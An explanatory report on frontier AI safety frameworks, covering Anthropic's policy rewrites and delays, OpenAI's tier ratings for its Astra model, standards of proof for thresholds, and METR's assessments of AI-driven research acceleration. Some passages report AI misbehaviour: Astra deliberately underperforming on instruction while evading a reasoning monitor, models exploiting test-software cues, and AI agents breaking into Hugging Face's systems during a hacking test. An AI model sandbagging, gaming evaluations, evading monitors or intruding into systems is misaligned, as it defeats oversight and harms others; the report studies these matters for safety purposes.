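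Another reason was political. Anthropic had hoped its thresholds would persuade governments and other companies to act together, but governments had moved slowly and turned towards competitiveness and growth.

The third was that the highest safeguards might be impossible for one company to implement. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, an American research organisation, which found that security against top-priority operations by the most capable states is "currently not possible". Anthropic could have made the requirements for its upper levels easier to meet, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

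Williams and Freund describe another problem with the old rule. If crossing a threshold requires very costly safeguards or even a pause, the company has a reason not to declare that it has crossed one. A severe consequence can therefore put staff under pressure to read the category's definition narrowly or to ask for more proof. Easing the consequence might make Anthropic more candid about what its models can do.

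Williams and Freund at first disliked the rewrite but came to view it more favourably. They think Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and pause, which Anthropic believed would mean falling behind. It could keep the promise and use the exception, which would tempt it to argue that its own models added little risk. Or it could drop the promise openly and offer something in return, such as regular Risk Reports and a public list of safety goals. They prefer the third option because they think honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company won't keep.

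Their judgement rests on a forecast that Anthropic would not have kept its promise. The record up to February 2026 gives this forecast only limited support. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which pausing would let careless rivals take the lead, had "not yet arisen". It had also met the ASL-3 standard at reasonable cost, and it said the old policy had led it to build better safeguards. The forecast may still be right about the higher levels, which would be far more expensive to meet.

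Holden Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewrite at Anthropic, argued in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always been able to revise its policy. It had also warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But he conceded that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast". Williams and Freund add that Anthropic failed to correct this impression.

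In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz argued that the rewritten policy broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Someone who took a job at Anthropic because of the pause commitment, for example, cannot easily undo that choice. He also wrote that he would normally read the exact text of such a policy more closely, but that this one's basic principle was flexibility.

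Whether a tier still binds its developer can be tested by asking what the company must do differently after a model crosses the threshold. If nothing changes, the tier is arguably only a description. Anthropic's threshold for known weapons still requires a substantial response, because the company has committed to maintaining its ASL-3 protections.

The critics have a stronger case on the threshold for automated AI research. Some of the projects listed as Anthropic's response were already under way. By April 2026, for instance, Anthropic had launched the ambitious security research that the policy describes. According to Zinner, Anthropic told investors in November that it had met the threshold and was still "evaluating the implications".

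Meeting the threshold still creates some obligations for Anthropic. It must get an outside review of any Risk Report that covers such a model if it has removed important information from the public version. It must also delay its work if it is clearly in the lead or if all its competitors are demonstrably safer. The threshold is therefore more than a description, but for a company in a close race, most of the remaining requirements are research and reporting.

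Those reports could still be useful. Anthropic has promised to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous. If it relies heavily on the comparison with rivals to justify going ahead, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must approve the report. Williams and Freund doubt that such a report would alarm the public as much as a pause would. They also worry that other developers will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without becoming more open.

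### What Anthropic paused in November 2026

In an essay dated 30 November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described several delays. These are a test of how the company behaves under the new policy.

| What Anthropic held back | For how long | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| General release of new frontier models | Until its misuse classifiers improve | The classifiers were not yet good enough for more capable models |
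| Full internal use of one frontier model | No length given | Further testing, and stronger monitoring and controls |
| Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | To secure the model's weights and improve its alignment |
| Use of each new frontier model in research to improve later ones | 14 days, as an experiment | A first step towards a limit on AI improving itself |

Misuse classifiers are programs that check requests and answers for dangerous content. Pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, happens long before the public can use the model.

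News reports partly merged these delays. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) applies the six weeks to a model's public release. The headline of *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) also refers to a release, but the article describes a delay in training. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) correctly links the six weeks to pretraining. In the passage Johnson quotes, Amodei says the pause in releases had already delayed some launches, but he doesn't give its length.

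Amodei called Anthropic's actions "voluntary and unilateral", and the policy supports that description. Anthropic had announced on 10 November that it had met the threshold for automated AI research, but under the current policy, meeting it requires a delay only in the two cases involving competitors, and neither seems to apply. Amodei wrote that leading US companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", which is hard to reconcile with clear evidence that no rival will soon have a similar model. He also presented Anthropic as an example for other companies to follow, not as one trying to catch up with safer rivals.

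The threshold for known weapons is a more plausible cause of the pause in releases. Anthropic's plan for that threshold includes classifiers at least as robust as its first ones, so a new model with worse protection would have to wait. But Amodei said the classifiers fall short of what "we believe more capable models require", which suggests a higher standard than the existing one. Johnson's article also mentions hacking as a danger, and the policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. The public evidence therefore suggests that the company chose to pause releases, although an internal finding about weapons could have contributed to the decision.

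In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it could pause whenever it saw fit, even if its policy did not require it. In the current text, it goes further and promises that it "would strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer.

The November delays count against the idea that a company will pause only if a tier forces it to. They also took staff away from other work. Nolan reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security and was moving more than 100 others. Its shares still rose by roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement. But a delay of six weeks is shorter than the few months that Amodei thinks usually separate the leading companies, so it does not show what Anthropic would do if making a model safe took a year and meant losing the lead.

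Under the 2023 promise, Anthropic would have had to pause if its models' capabilities had advanced faster than it could put the required safeguards in place. This time it decided that its safeguards were inadequate, and it will also decide when they are good enough. Amodei said that the company could extend the training delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. If Anthropic resumes then with safeguards that outsiders consider too weak, they can argue that it has judged badly, but they will have difficulty pointing to a broken commitment unless its protections have fallen below ASL-3.

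## From proving a threshold was crossed to being unable to rule it out

Anthropic and OpenAI have both applied a tier's safeguards to models without showing that the models had crossed the tier's threshold. They did so because they could not rule it out.

### How a test score becomes a decision

OpenAI runs automated tests on every model its framework covers before release. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score OpenAI chose beforehand as a sign that a model may have reached a tier. Staff send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders, which can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the capability threshold, or ask for more research. The group also considers how reliable each test is. OpenAI treats any result as a lower bound on the model's capability, because users may later find prompts or tools that improve its performance. Its rules for this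 step don't state how sure the group must be to reach a conclusion.

Anthropic's October 2024 policy more explicitly required the company to show that a model was unlikely to reach any threshold, even after the improvements that outsiders could be expected to make to it. If Anthropic could not show this, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". A model could therefore be under the stronger safeguards either because it had crossed the threshold or because Anthropic could not rule that out.

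### A numerical example

Suppose a developer sets a threshold at 50 points on a 100-point test, and its new model scores 40. The score has a standard error of 8 points, meaning it would typically vary by about that much if the developer repeated the test with different questions of the same kind. Adding 1.645 standard errors, or about 13 points, gives a one-sided 95% upper bound of about 53, and subtracting the same amount gives a lower bound of about 27.

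If the developer must rule out that the model has crossed the threshold of 50, the model goes into the tier because the upper bound is 53, but if the developer must show that the model has crossed it, the model stays out because the lower bound is only 27.

| Score | Lower bound | Upper bound | Verdict if crossing must be ruled out | Verdict if crossing must be shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 17 | 43 | Out | Out |
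| 40 | 27 | 53 | In | Out |
| 60 | 47 | 73 | In | Out |
| 70 | 57 | 83 | In | In |

For any score between about 37 and 63, the standard of proof determines whether the model is placed in the tier. The two standards also lead to opposite mistakes. A developer that must rule out that a model crossed the threshold would place one with a true ability of 40 in the tier about two times in three, although that model is well below the threshold. A developer that must prove that a model crossed it would leave out one with a true ability of 60 just as often.

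The choice of standard also affects how much testing a company wants to do. With four times as many questions, the standard error would fall to 4 and the upper bound for a score of 40 would fall to about 47, so the developer could rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. A company that has to rule out a danger therefore has a reason to test thoroughly. If the tier applied only once a crossing was proven, the company could keep the model out of it by running a small, noisy test.

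However, the standard error only accounts for random error. If the testers used poor prompts and the model could have scored 55 with better ones, adding more questions would only make the developer more confident in the wrong answer.

### Claude Opus 4 and the ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with its ASL-3 protections, which its policy required for models that crossed the CBRN-3 weapons threshold. The company had not determined that Opus 4 had crossed that threshold. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) states that Anthropic "could not rule out the need" for the standard and was applying it as a precaution.

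Anthropic had cleared its previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as far enough below the threshold. Opus 4 did clearly better than that model on some weapons-related tests, including tasks about acquiring viruses, and some outside testers reported that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tried. Claude Sonnet 4, from the same generation, improved more modestly, and Anthropic judged that it did not approach the threshold. The results for Opus 4 did not establish whether it had crossed the threshold.

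Anthropic also wrote that determining whether a model has crossed a threshold takes longer as models get closer to it. For instance, in the numerical example, the original test is enough to rule out a crossing if the model scores 20, but ruling it out at a score of 45 would take a test with about seven times as many questions.

It is less clear whether Anthropic had a choice. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, the announcement that accompanied the report, calls the step proactive and says the policy allows the company to err on the side of caution. But it also says the policy requires stronger protections if Anthropic has "not yet determined" that a model is sufficiently far below a threshold. By that account, Anthropic had to apply the safeguards once it could not make that determination.

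The difference matters for removing the safeguards later. Anthropic wrote in its announcement that it might remove or adjust them if it concluded that Opus 4 had not surpassed the threshold. Read literally, this is a lower standard than the policy set for releasing a model without the safeguards, because a model just below the threshold would meet it without being "sufficiently far below".

### OpenAI's first High ratings

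OpenAI made similar decisions about its High tier. It began strengthening its biology safeguards in June 2025, as its models approached the tier. The following month it treated ChatGPT Agent, which could carry out tasks online for a user, as High for biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In February 2026, OpenAI deployed its first model "treated as High capability in cybersecurity".

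More than a year after that first biology rating, OpenAI still called Astra's High rating in biology precautionary. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document OpenAI published with the model, includes the test results behind the decision. Four tests covered laboratory skills. OpenAI also calculated a conservative upper bound by counting every refusal as a correct answer.

| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
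|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

With the adjustment, Astra passed three of the four thresholds. Without it, the model would have passed two.

The adjustment is reasonable because OpenAI trained Astra to refuse dangerous questions, so a refusal does not show that the model lacks the knowledge. But counting every refusal as correct assumes that Astra would have answered all of those questions correctly. The tacit knowledge test has 60 questions, so the percentages fit 38 correct answers and 16 refusals. SecureBio, a nonprofit that also tested Astra, excludes refused questions from its scores, which would give 38 out of 44, or 86%. Depending on how refusals are counted, the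 same answers can score 63%, 86% or 90% against a threshold of 80%.

OpenAI was less cautious about the next tier up, Critical. To check whether Astra had reached that tier for biology, it ran four tests of biological design and prediction. Where safety training might hide the model's abilities, OpenAI tested a version trained not to refuse. Astra scored below all four indicative thresholds, and OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat the model as Critical. On one test, Astra scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. OpenAI compared the score directly with the threshold, whereas a strict rule-out standard would also require checking whether better prompts or tools could close the gap.

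### Astra and the Critical tier for cybersecurity

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. It had concluded this the night before, after a few days of tests and expert assessments. OpenAI was already tightening its security because AI agents working on a hacking test had earlier broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks afterwards, including some of Astra's.

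| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and began monitoring all its use of tools |
| 18 August | Reported that its largest planned training run and many other Astra tasks were still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run that it had held back |
| 1 September | Concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release |
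| 3 September | Released Astra |

OpenAI estimated in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. If the monitoring system flagged a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expected staff to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

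A model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a general goal. To test this, OpenAI's experts asked Astra to break into a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel. They supervised the work for safety but could not offer ideas. Astra developed a working attack on a version of the browser that lacked some of its usual protections in 29 hours, then adapted it to the official release in another 12. It broke into the operating system within 12 hours.

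Irregular, a security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's earlier model. However, Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI's two laboratory targets were hardened, but the definition requires "many". The evidence was much stronger than in early August, and OpenAI now wrote that it believed Astra met the threshold. But the tests did not establish every part of the definition, so the final rating also involved judgement.

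The framework requires more than pausing selected work when a model reaches Critical. OpenAI had committed to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. It had also expected to update the framework before any model reached this tier, but Astra reached it first. OpenAI could argue that the controls it introduced in August were the missing standard, but outsiders cannot check this against the framework, which doesn't describe a Critical standard.

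It is also unclear whether the commitment to halt applied while OpenAI was unable to rule out Critical. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI requires extra safeguards during development for models it forecasts will reach Critical, but it ties the halt to reaching the threshold. In Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company described its plan as slowing development until it had the right safeguards in place.

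Before the release, OpenAI trained Astra to better resist jailbreaks. In one set of tests, the model refused 91.5% of disallowed hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also added a system that can stop the model if it appears to take unauthorised actions, and initially limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the company warned that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

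### Tests that changed under the same definitions

Developers have also changed the tests, and some changes make it harder to rule out that a model has crossed a threshold.

In Anthropic's first policy, the test was almost part of the definition. A model showed early signs of being able to replicate itself if it succeeded at 50% of the tasks in an appendix. Anthropic later replaced these placeholder tasks without revising the text. It reported this in October 2024, along with its failure to establish the sixfold safety margin, and admitted that it had finished its latest round of tests three days late. The new policy extended the interval between tests from three months to six, which Anthropic said would prevent rushed work.

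A more serious admission was that some tests had left out basic ways of improving a model's performance, such as letting it reason step by step, or letting it try several times and keeping the best answer. Anthropic thought there was little risk of substantially underestimating its models. In *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, an Anthropic employee corrected this and wrote that the tests had missed a significant amount of ability. The employee argued that the models were still so far from the thresholds that better testing would probably not have changed the conclusion. In the numerical example, a model that scores 15 would still be below 50 if better prompting added 20 points, but a model that scores 40 would not. The argument was reasonable in 2024, but it becomes weaker as models approach a threshold.

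The October 2024 policy also required Anthropic to fully assess a model if it had at least four times the "effective compute" of the last fully assessed model, or if six months of improvements in drawing out abilities had accumulated. Effective compute combines the computing used in training with improvements in algorithms, so a model trained with twice the computing and algorithms twice as efficient would count as a fourfold increase. Outsiders could not easily measure this, but the rule fixed when Anthropic had to reassess. Anthropic dropped the rule in the February 2026 rewrite, when it replaced the section on capability assessments with one on Risk Reports.

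Other tests stopped being useful because models became too good at them. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known browser flaws into working attacks, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. Memorization may explain part of this score. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, recalled a different one and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended. It also retired two tests it had used to detect High cyber capability, because models were scoring near the top.

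Once a test reaches this point, it can no longer rule anything out, as Anthropic found with its quick biology tests. Until the developer has a harder test or results from a slow laboratory trial, it can only say that it cannot rule out the danger. In February 2026, Anthropic reported similar difficulty ruling out that its threshold for AI research had been crossed.

OpenAI retired two of its three earlier tests for Critical biology and introduced three new ones. In one of the old tests, a model had to identify which of five proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. Some early versions of Astra inferred from the name of a setting in the test software that only one would. The new tests use unpublished laboratory data, which models cannot have memorised. But OpenAI found it difficult to set indicative thresholds for them and expects to change both the methods and the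 thresholds as it learns more.

Low scores may also become less reliable. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught less than 11% of the questions it had deliberately got wrong. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment is not evidence that it hid its abilities in the real tests. But OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model did try to underperform covertly.

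### The case for and against precaution

The Astra case strongly supports acting early. OpenAI began adding safeguards 25 days before it concluded that the model met the Critical threshold. If it had waited, its staff could have kept working with Astra under weaker security for most of August, even though the model may already have been able to break into well-protected software. Anthropic made a related argument about Opus 4, writing that activating protections early let it develop and refine them before it needed them.

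However, a tier becomes less informative when it includes both models that have crossed the threshold and models that the developer cannot show to be below it. In the numerical example, models that score 40 and 70 both enter the tier under the rule-out standard, but only the one that scores 70 has shown the dangerous ability. The distinction confused at least one reader of the Effective Altruism Forum post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, who asked how reaching ASL-3 differed from "treating the model as if it had reached ASL-3". Anthropic had disclosed the difference, but the label did not show it.

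A precautionary rating can also last a long time. For biology, OpenAI began preparing for High in June 2025 and still called Astra's rating precautionary in September 2026, adding that further laboratory studies might change it. For cybersecurity, it moved from being unable to rule out Critical to a firm conclusion in less than a month. Biology takes longer partly because testing whether a model helps novices in a laboratory requires a long trial with people, whereas experts can watch a model break into a browser within two days.

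Repeated precautionary ratings may also make the label routine, a risk with public alert scales too. So far there is little sign that this has weakened OpenAI's safeguards, since the company says it has strengthened its cyber protections with each launch since February. The loss is mainly to readers, who can't use the rating to tell new leading models apart if every one is rated High for biology as a precaution. The only remaining distinction is then between High and Critical, which in biology now depends heavily on four tests, three of them new, with indicative thresholds that OpenAI calls preliminary.

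## One threshold followed through its revisions: AI that speeds up AI research

If AI systems take over much of the work of building better AI, models could improve faster than people can test them or make rules for them. Anthropic started in 2023 with tests of a related ability, autonomy, and has had a threshold for AI research itself since October 2024.

| Version | Definition | Test | Consequence |
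|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 (1.0) | "low-level autonomous capabilities", as part of ASL-3 | Practical tasks that take an expert 2 to 8 hours | ASL-3 safeguards, or a pause until they are ready |
| October 2024 (2.0) | Fully automating entry-level AI research, or dramatically accelerating "effective scaling" | Full assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute, or after six months of better testing methods | Stronger safeguards, not yet set out separately for the two abilities |
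| March 2025 (2.1) | AI R&D-4: fully automating entry-level AI research. Level above: dramatic acceleration | Same schedule; by early 2026, mainly a staff survey | AI R&D-4: ASL-3 security and a written case about misaligned goals. Level above: at least ASL-4 security |
| February 2026 (3.0) | AI that can "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" | Evidence set out in a Risk Report | Research and reporting by Anthropic; security against states becomes a recommendation to the industry |
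| April 2026 (3.1) | The same doubling, now explicitly of progress in AI capabilities | Risk Report | No change |
| July 2026 (3.4) | A model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or a doubled pace of progress with automation plausibly a substantial cause | Trends across models, leading indicators and forecasts | Research and reporting, including full logging of AI development |

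The 2023 tests measured research ability only indirectly, since Anthropic chose them mainly to find out whether a model could survive and copy itself. In October 2024, Anthropic put two research abilities into one threshold, and in March 2025 it separated them. The first was doing all the work of an entry-level researcher, and the second was dramatically accelerating effective scaling, the growth in effective compute. AI could have the first ability without the second, for example if it did all of a company's entry-level research but progress still depended on how many experiments the company's chips could run.

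The latest policy no longer has the entry-level threshold. Suppose a model can do everything an entry-level researcher does, but senior staff still have to choose the experiments, and the company's progress runs at 1.5 times its old pace. That model would have reached AI R&D-4 in 2025, but it would not meet the current threshold, because it can't replace the whole research staff and the pace of progress has not doubled.

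This change had less practical effect than it might have, because Anthropic was already doing much of what AI R&D-4 would have required. Its leading models already had ASL-3 protections, and when it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. The August 2026 Risk Report spends more than 60 pages on misalignment. However, a promise to report on new models is easier to drop quietly than a requirement attached to a threshold.

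The second path in the current policy is a doubled pace of progress, and Zinner sets out its conditions. The pace must be twice what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and also twice the fastest extended progress it has observed without such help. Automation, rather than extra staff or computing, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. Anthropic must also think that progress will probably accelerate further if the trend continues.

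These conditions use a stricter baseline than the February 2026 wording. Suppose an index of AI ability rose by an average of 10 points a year from 2018 to 2024, and by 15 points a year in its fastest sustained stretch without AI help. If it now rises by 24 points a year, progress is 2.4 times the average but only 1.6 times the fastest stretch. That would meet the February threshold but not the current one.

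The current wording is looser, however, about the role of AI. In February, Anthropic described AI that doubles the rate of progress, which a strict reader could take to mean that AI alone must produce the doubling. Under the current wording, AI need only be a substantial cause.

### Twice the productivity, less than twice the progress

Since April 2026, Anthropic's threshold has explicitly meant a doubling of progress in capabilities, not of researchers' productivity. The two differ greatly because research also needs computing power, and AI assistance does not directly supply more chips.

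A simple formula shows the size of the gap. Suppose progress depends equally on labour and computing power, so that

pace of progress = √(labour × computing power),

with all three set to 1 at the start. Labour here means useful research work, whoever or whatever does it. If AI doubles labour and computing power stays the same, the pace rises to √2, or about 1.41.

| Labour | Computing power | Pace of progress |
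|---|---|---|
| 2 times | Unchanged | 1.41 times |
| 4 times | Unchanged | 2 times |
| 2 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 12 times | Unchanged | 3.46 times |

A company in the first row would have crossed the threshold on the productivity reading but would be well short of it on the reading Anthropic chose. AI would have to make the staff four times as productive to double progress through labour alone.

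In the third row, the pace of progress has doubled, but AI and extra chips contributed equally, and either alone would have produced a pace of 1.41. Assessors would have to decide whether half of the acceleration is a "substantial part" of it. They would also have to separate the two causes using a company's real records, which is much harder than separating them in a formula.

Nobody knows whether labour and computing power matter equally. If labour had a weight of 0.7 and computing power 0.3, doubling labour would raise the pace of progress to 1.62 times its original level, and a company would need about 2.7 times the labour to double the pace. With the weights reversed, doubling labour would raise the pace to only 1.23 times its original level, and doubling the pace would take about ten times the labour. Two people could therefore agree on how much AI helps researchers and still disagree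 about whether the pace of progress has doubled.

Productivity is also difficult to measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers produced eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in the years before AI agents, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain in productivity. The additional code may be worse or wordier, and researchers do other things besides coding. If a researcher spends half of each week coding and AI makes that half ten times faster, the whole week's work takes 55% as long, which makes the researcher about 1.8 times as productive. By the formula above, that would speed up progress by a factor of only 1.35.

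Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used the rise in code to estimate how much a researcher's total output had grown. He assumed that each line was as good and as concise as before 2025, and in every economic model he tried, output more than doubled. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. Even if he is right, doubling researchers' output would not by itself double progress in the example with equal weights.

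Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines a claim that the model Mythos had made Anthropic's staff four times as productive. It interprets the claim strictly, to mean that Anthropic values its AI as much as it would value having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking, without any AI. It considers a gain that large very unlikely. In the formula with equal weights, such a gain would be exactly enough to double progress.

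### February 2026: Claude Opus 4.6

On 10 February 2026, two weeks before it rewrote the policy, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4. It also wrote that confidently ruling out the threshold was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like".

According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026), Anthropic based its assessment mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because Opus 4.6 did too well on most of the company's autonomy tests for them to be useful. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

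The lowest probability that employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". All 16 would have chosen it whether they put the chance at 45% or at 1%, and a company that wants to rule out a danger needs to tell these apart. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

Five of the 16 initially thought the chance was higher. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, so METR considered this summary inaccurate and expected Anthropic to correct it.

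METR saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it had only summaries of the conversations. Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, so any answers that mistakenly implied less risk would have stayed in the results. Employees could also read in the survey's title and opening lines that it would help to rule ASL-4 in or out.

METR still agreed that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR based this on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated an important field. It would probably have disagreed if it had only had the evidence in Anthropic's original report.

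Anthropic's February Risk Report was its first under version 3 of the policy, which had a threshold based on the pace of progress. METR's most important objection was that the report's main evidence, a survey about replacing an entry-level researcher, addressed the old threshold. A model that can't do an entry-level researcher's job surely can't automate research completely, but METR pointed out that AI could run all the experiments, write the code and analyse the results while people still chose the direction of research. Progress might then accelerate enormously without full automation.

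### August 2026: just under two

By August, Anthropic was estimating the pace of progress directly. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company reported that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into its products and that AI was making its research significantly faster. In the public version of its Risk Report, Anthropic put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2".

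Anthropic was less definite in the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate was an acceleration just below a factor of two, which it thought more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR read the private report and calculated that the figures for one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

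The public report described the estimate as "less than a factor of 2", which was true, but a reader could reasonably have imagined 1.3 or 1.5. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. Nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so a developer that had to rule out having crossed the threshold could not have done so with this number. Anthropic believed its estimate was too high, which is a reason to lean towards "not crossed", and Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned that way about the models of mid-July.

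How much a model seems to have improved can also depend on the measure. The August report covered Model 2, an unreleased model that Anthropic considered somewhat more capable than its Mythos 5 model. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* points out that Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on a broad index of ability, about a month's progress, but had made a big jump on a test of how well it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. He guessed that Anthropic had built it for internal work and hadn't given it a full range of general skills. If so, the broad index would understate how much Model 2 could speed up research.

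### METR's November assessment

METR published two documents on 5 November. In one, a review of the August report, it judged that Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by 15 July. The other, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined the company's more recent pace of AI R&D.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small METR team spent 11 weeks on the assessment, studying internal test scores, computing records and staffing data and interviewing roughly 15 employees. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

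The main public evidence came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Different ways of using the index led to quite different conclusions.

| Estimate of acceleration | How METR reached it |
|---|---|
| 1.9 times | Main analysis of the index after October 2025 |
| 1.5 to 2.8 times | Confidence interval for that analysis, covering only uncertainty in the models' scores |
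| 1.1 to 2.9 times | Different assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks is spread |
| 1.4 times | Models from other companies included |
| 1.3 to 3 times | Range that would not have surprised the team, given all its evidence |

Brinsa writes that METR thought most of the alternative assumptions about difficulty fitted the data roughly equally well. The index alone therefore can't show whether progress has doubled. Anthropic had also had a relatively slow period before late 2025, which could make the later acceleration look larger than it was. But newer unreleased models made a lasting change look more likely than a single jump.

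METR also relied on other evidence, but readers can't examine most of it. Anthropic redacted a majority of what METR had found most informative, explaining that it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers accelerate. That is a serious reason, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could worsen the danger that the threshold concerns. But the redactions leave the public relying heavily on METR's judgement, although METR chose its own methods and conclusions and could disclose where a redaction mattered.

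METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026 to AI. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed. One researcher described trying far more ideas because AI could build each experiment quickly, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

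In informal polls in October, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. With equal weights, the formula converts this to progress about 3.5 times as fast, well above METR's estimate of two. The two estimates could be consistent if labour had a weight of only about 0.28, but the simpler explanation is that people overestimate how much AI helps them. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

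Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated from METR's estimates that AI alone was speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of about 1.7. This is roughly the result if the causes of the speedup multiply together and AI supplies 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2 to the power 0.8 is 1.74). If AI instead supplied 80% of the extra progress, the factor would be 1.8. The current threshold does not require AI to double progress alone, but if it did, Anthropic would fall short, because both figures are below two.

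Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) left out some of this detail when it summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year ago. METR compared October 2026 with a period of more than a year and a half, and limited its conclusion to well-specified tasks. Much open-ended research, such as deciding which problem to work on, is hard to specify or grade.

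### November 2026: meeting a threshold by expecting to

Anthropic announced in a document for investors that it had met the threshold. It filed this document, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October to sell shares to the public, and amended it twice in the next 15 days. Zinner compares the three versions.

Anthropic first warned that it might not recognise a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that it had previously failed to recognise acceleration in time, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. It also deleted a sentence stating that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

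The day before, Anthropic had reached the opposite conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.2, with the caveat "though this assessment is uncertain". Anthropic also wrote in the same system card that the model did not seem close to being able to replace all of the company's researchers.

It makes sense for the policy to count a doubling that Anthropic only expects, because a benchmark score measures a finished model and so reflects research done months earlier. By the time the scores prove that progress has doubled, the models doing the research will already have changed. Anthropic's admission that it missed an earlier acceleration strengthens this argument.

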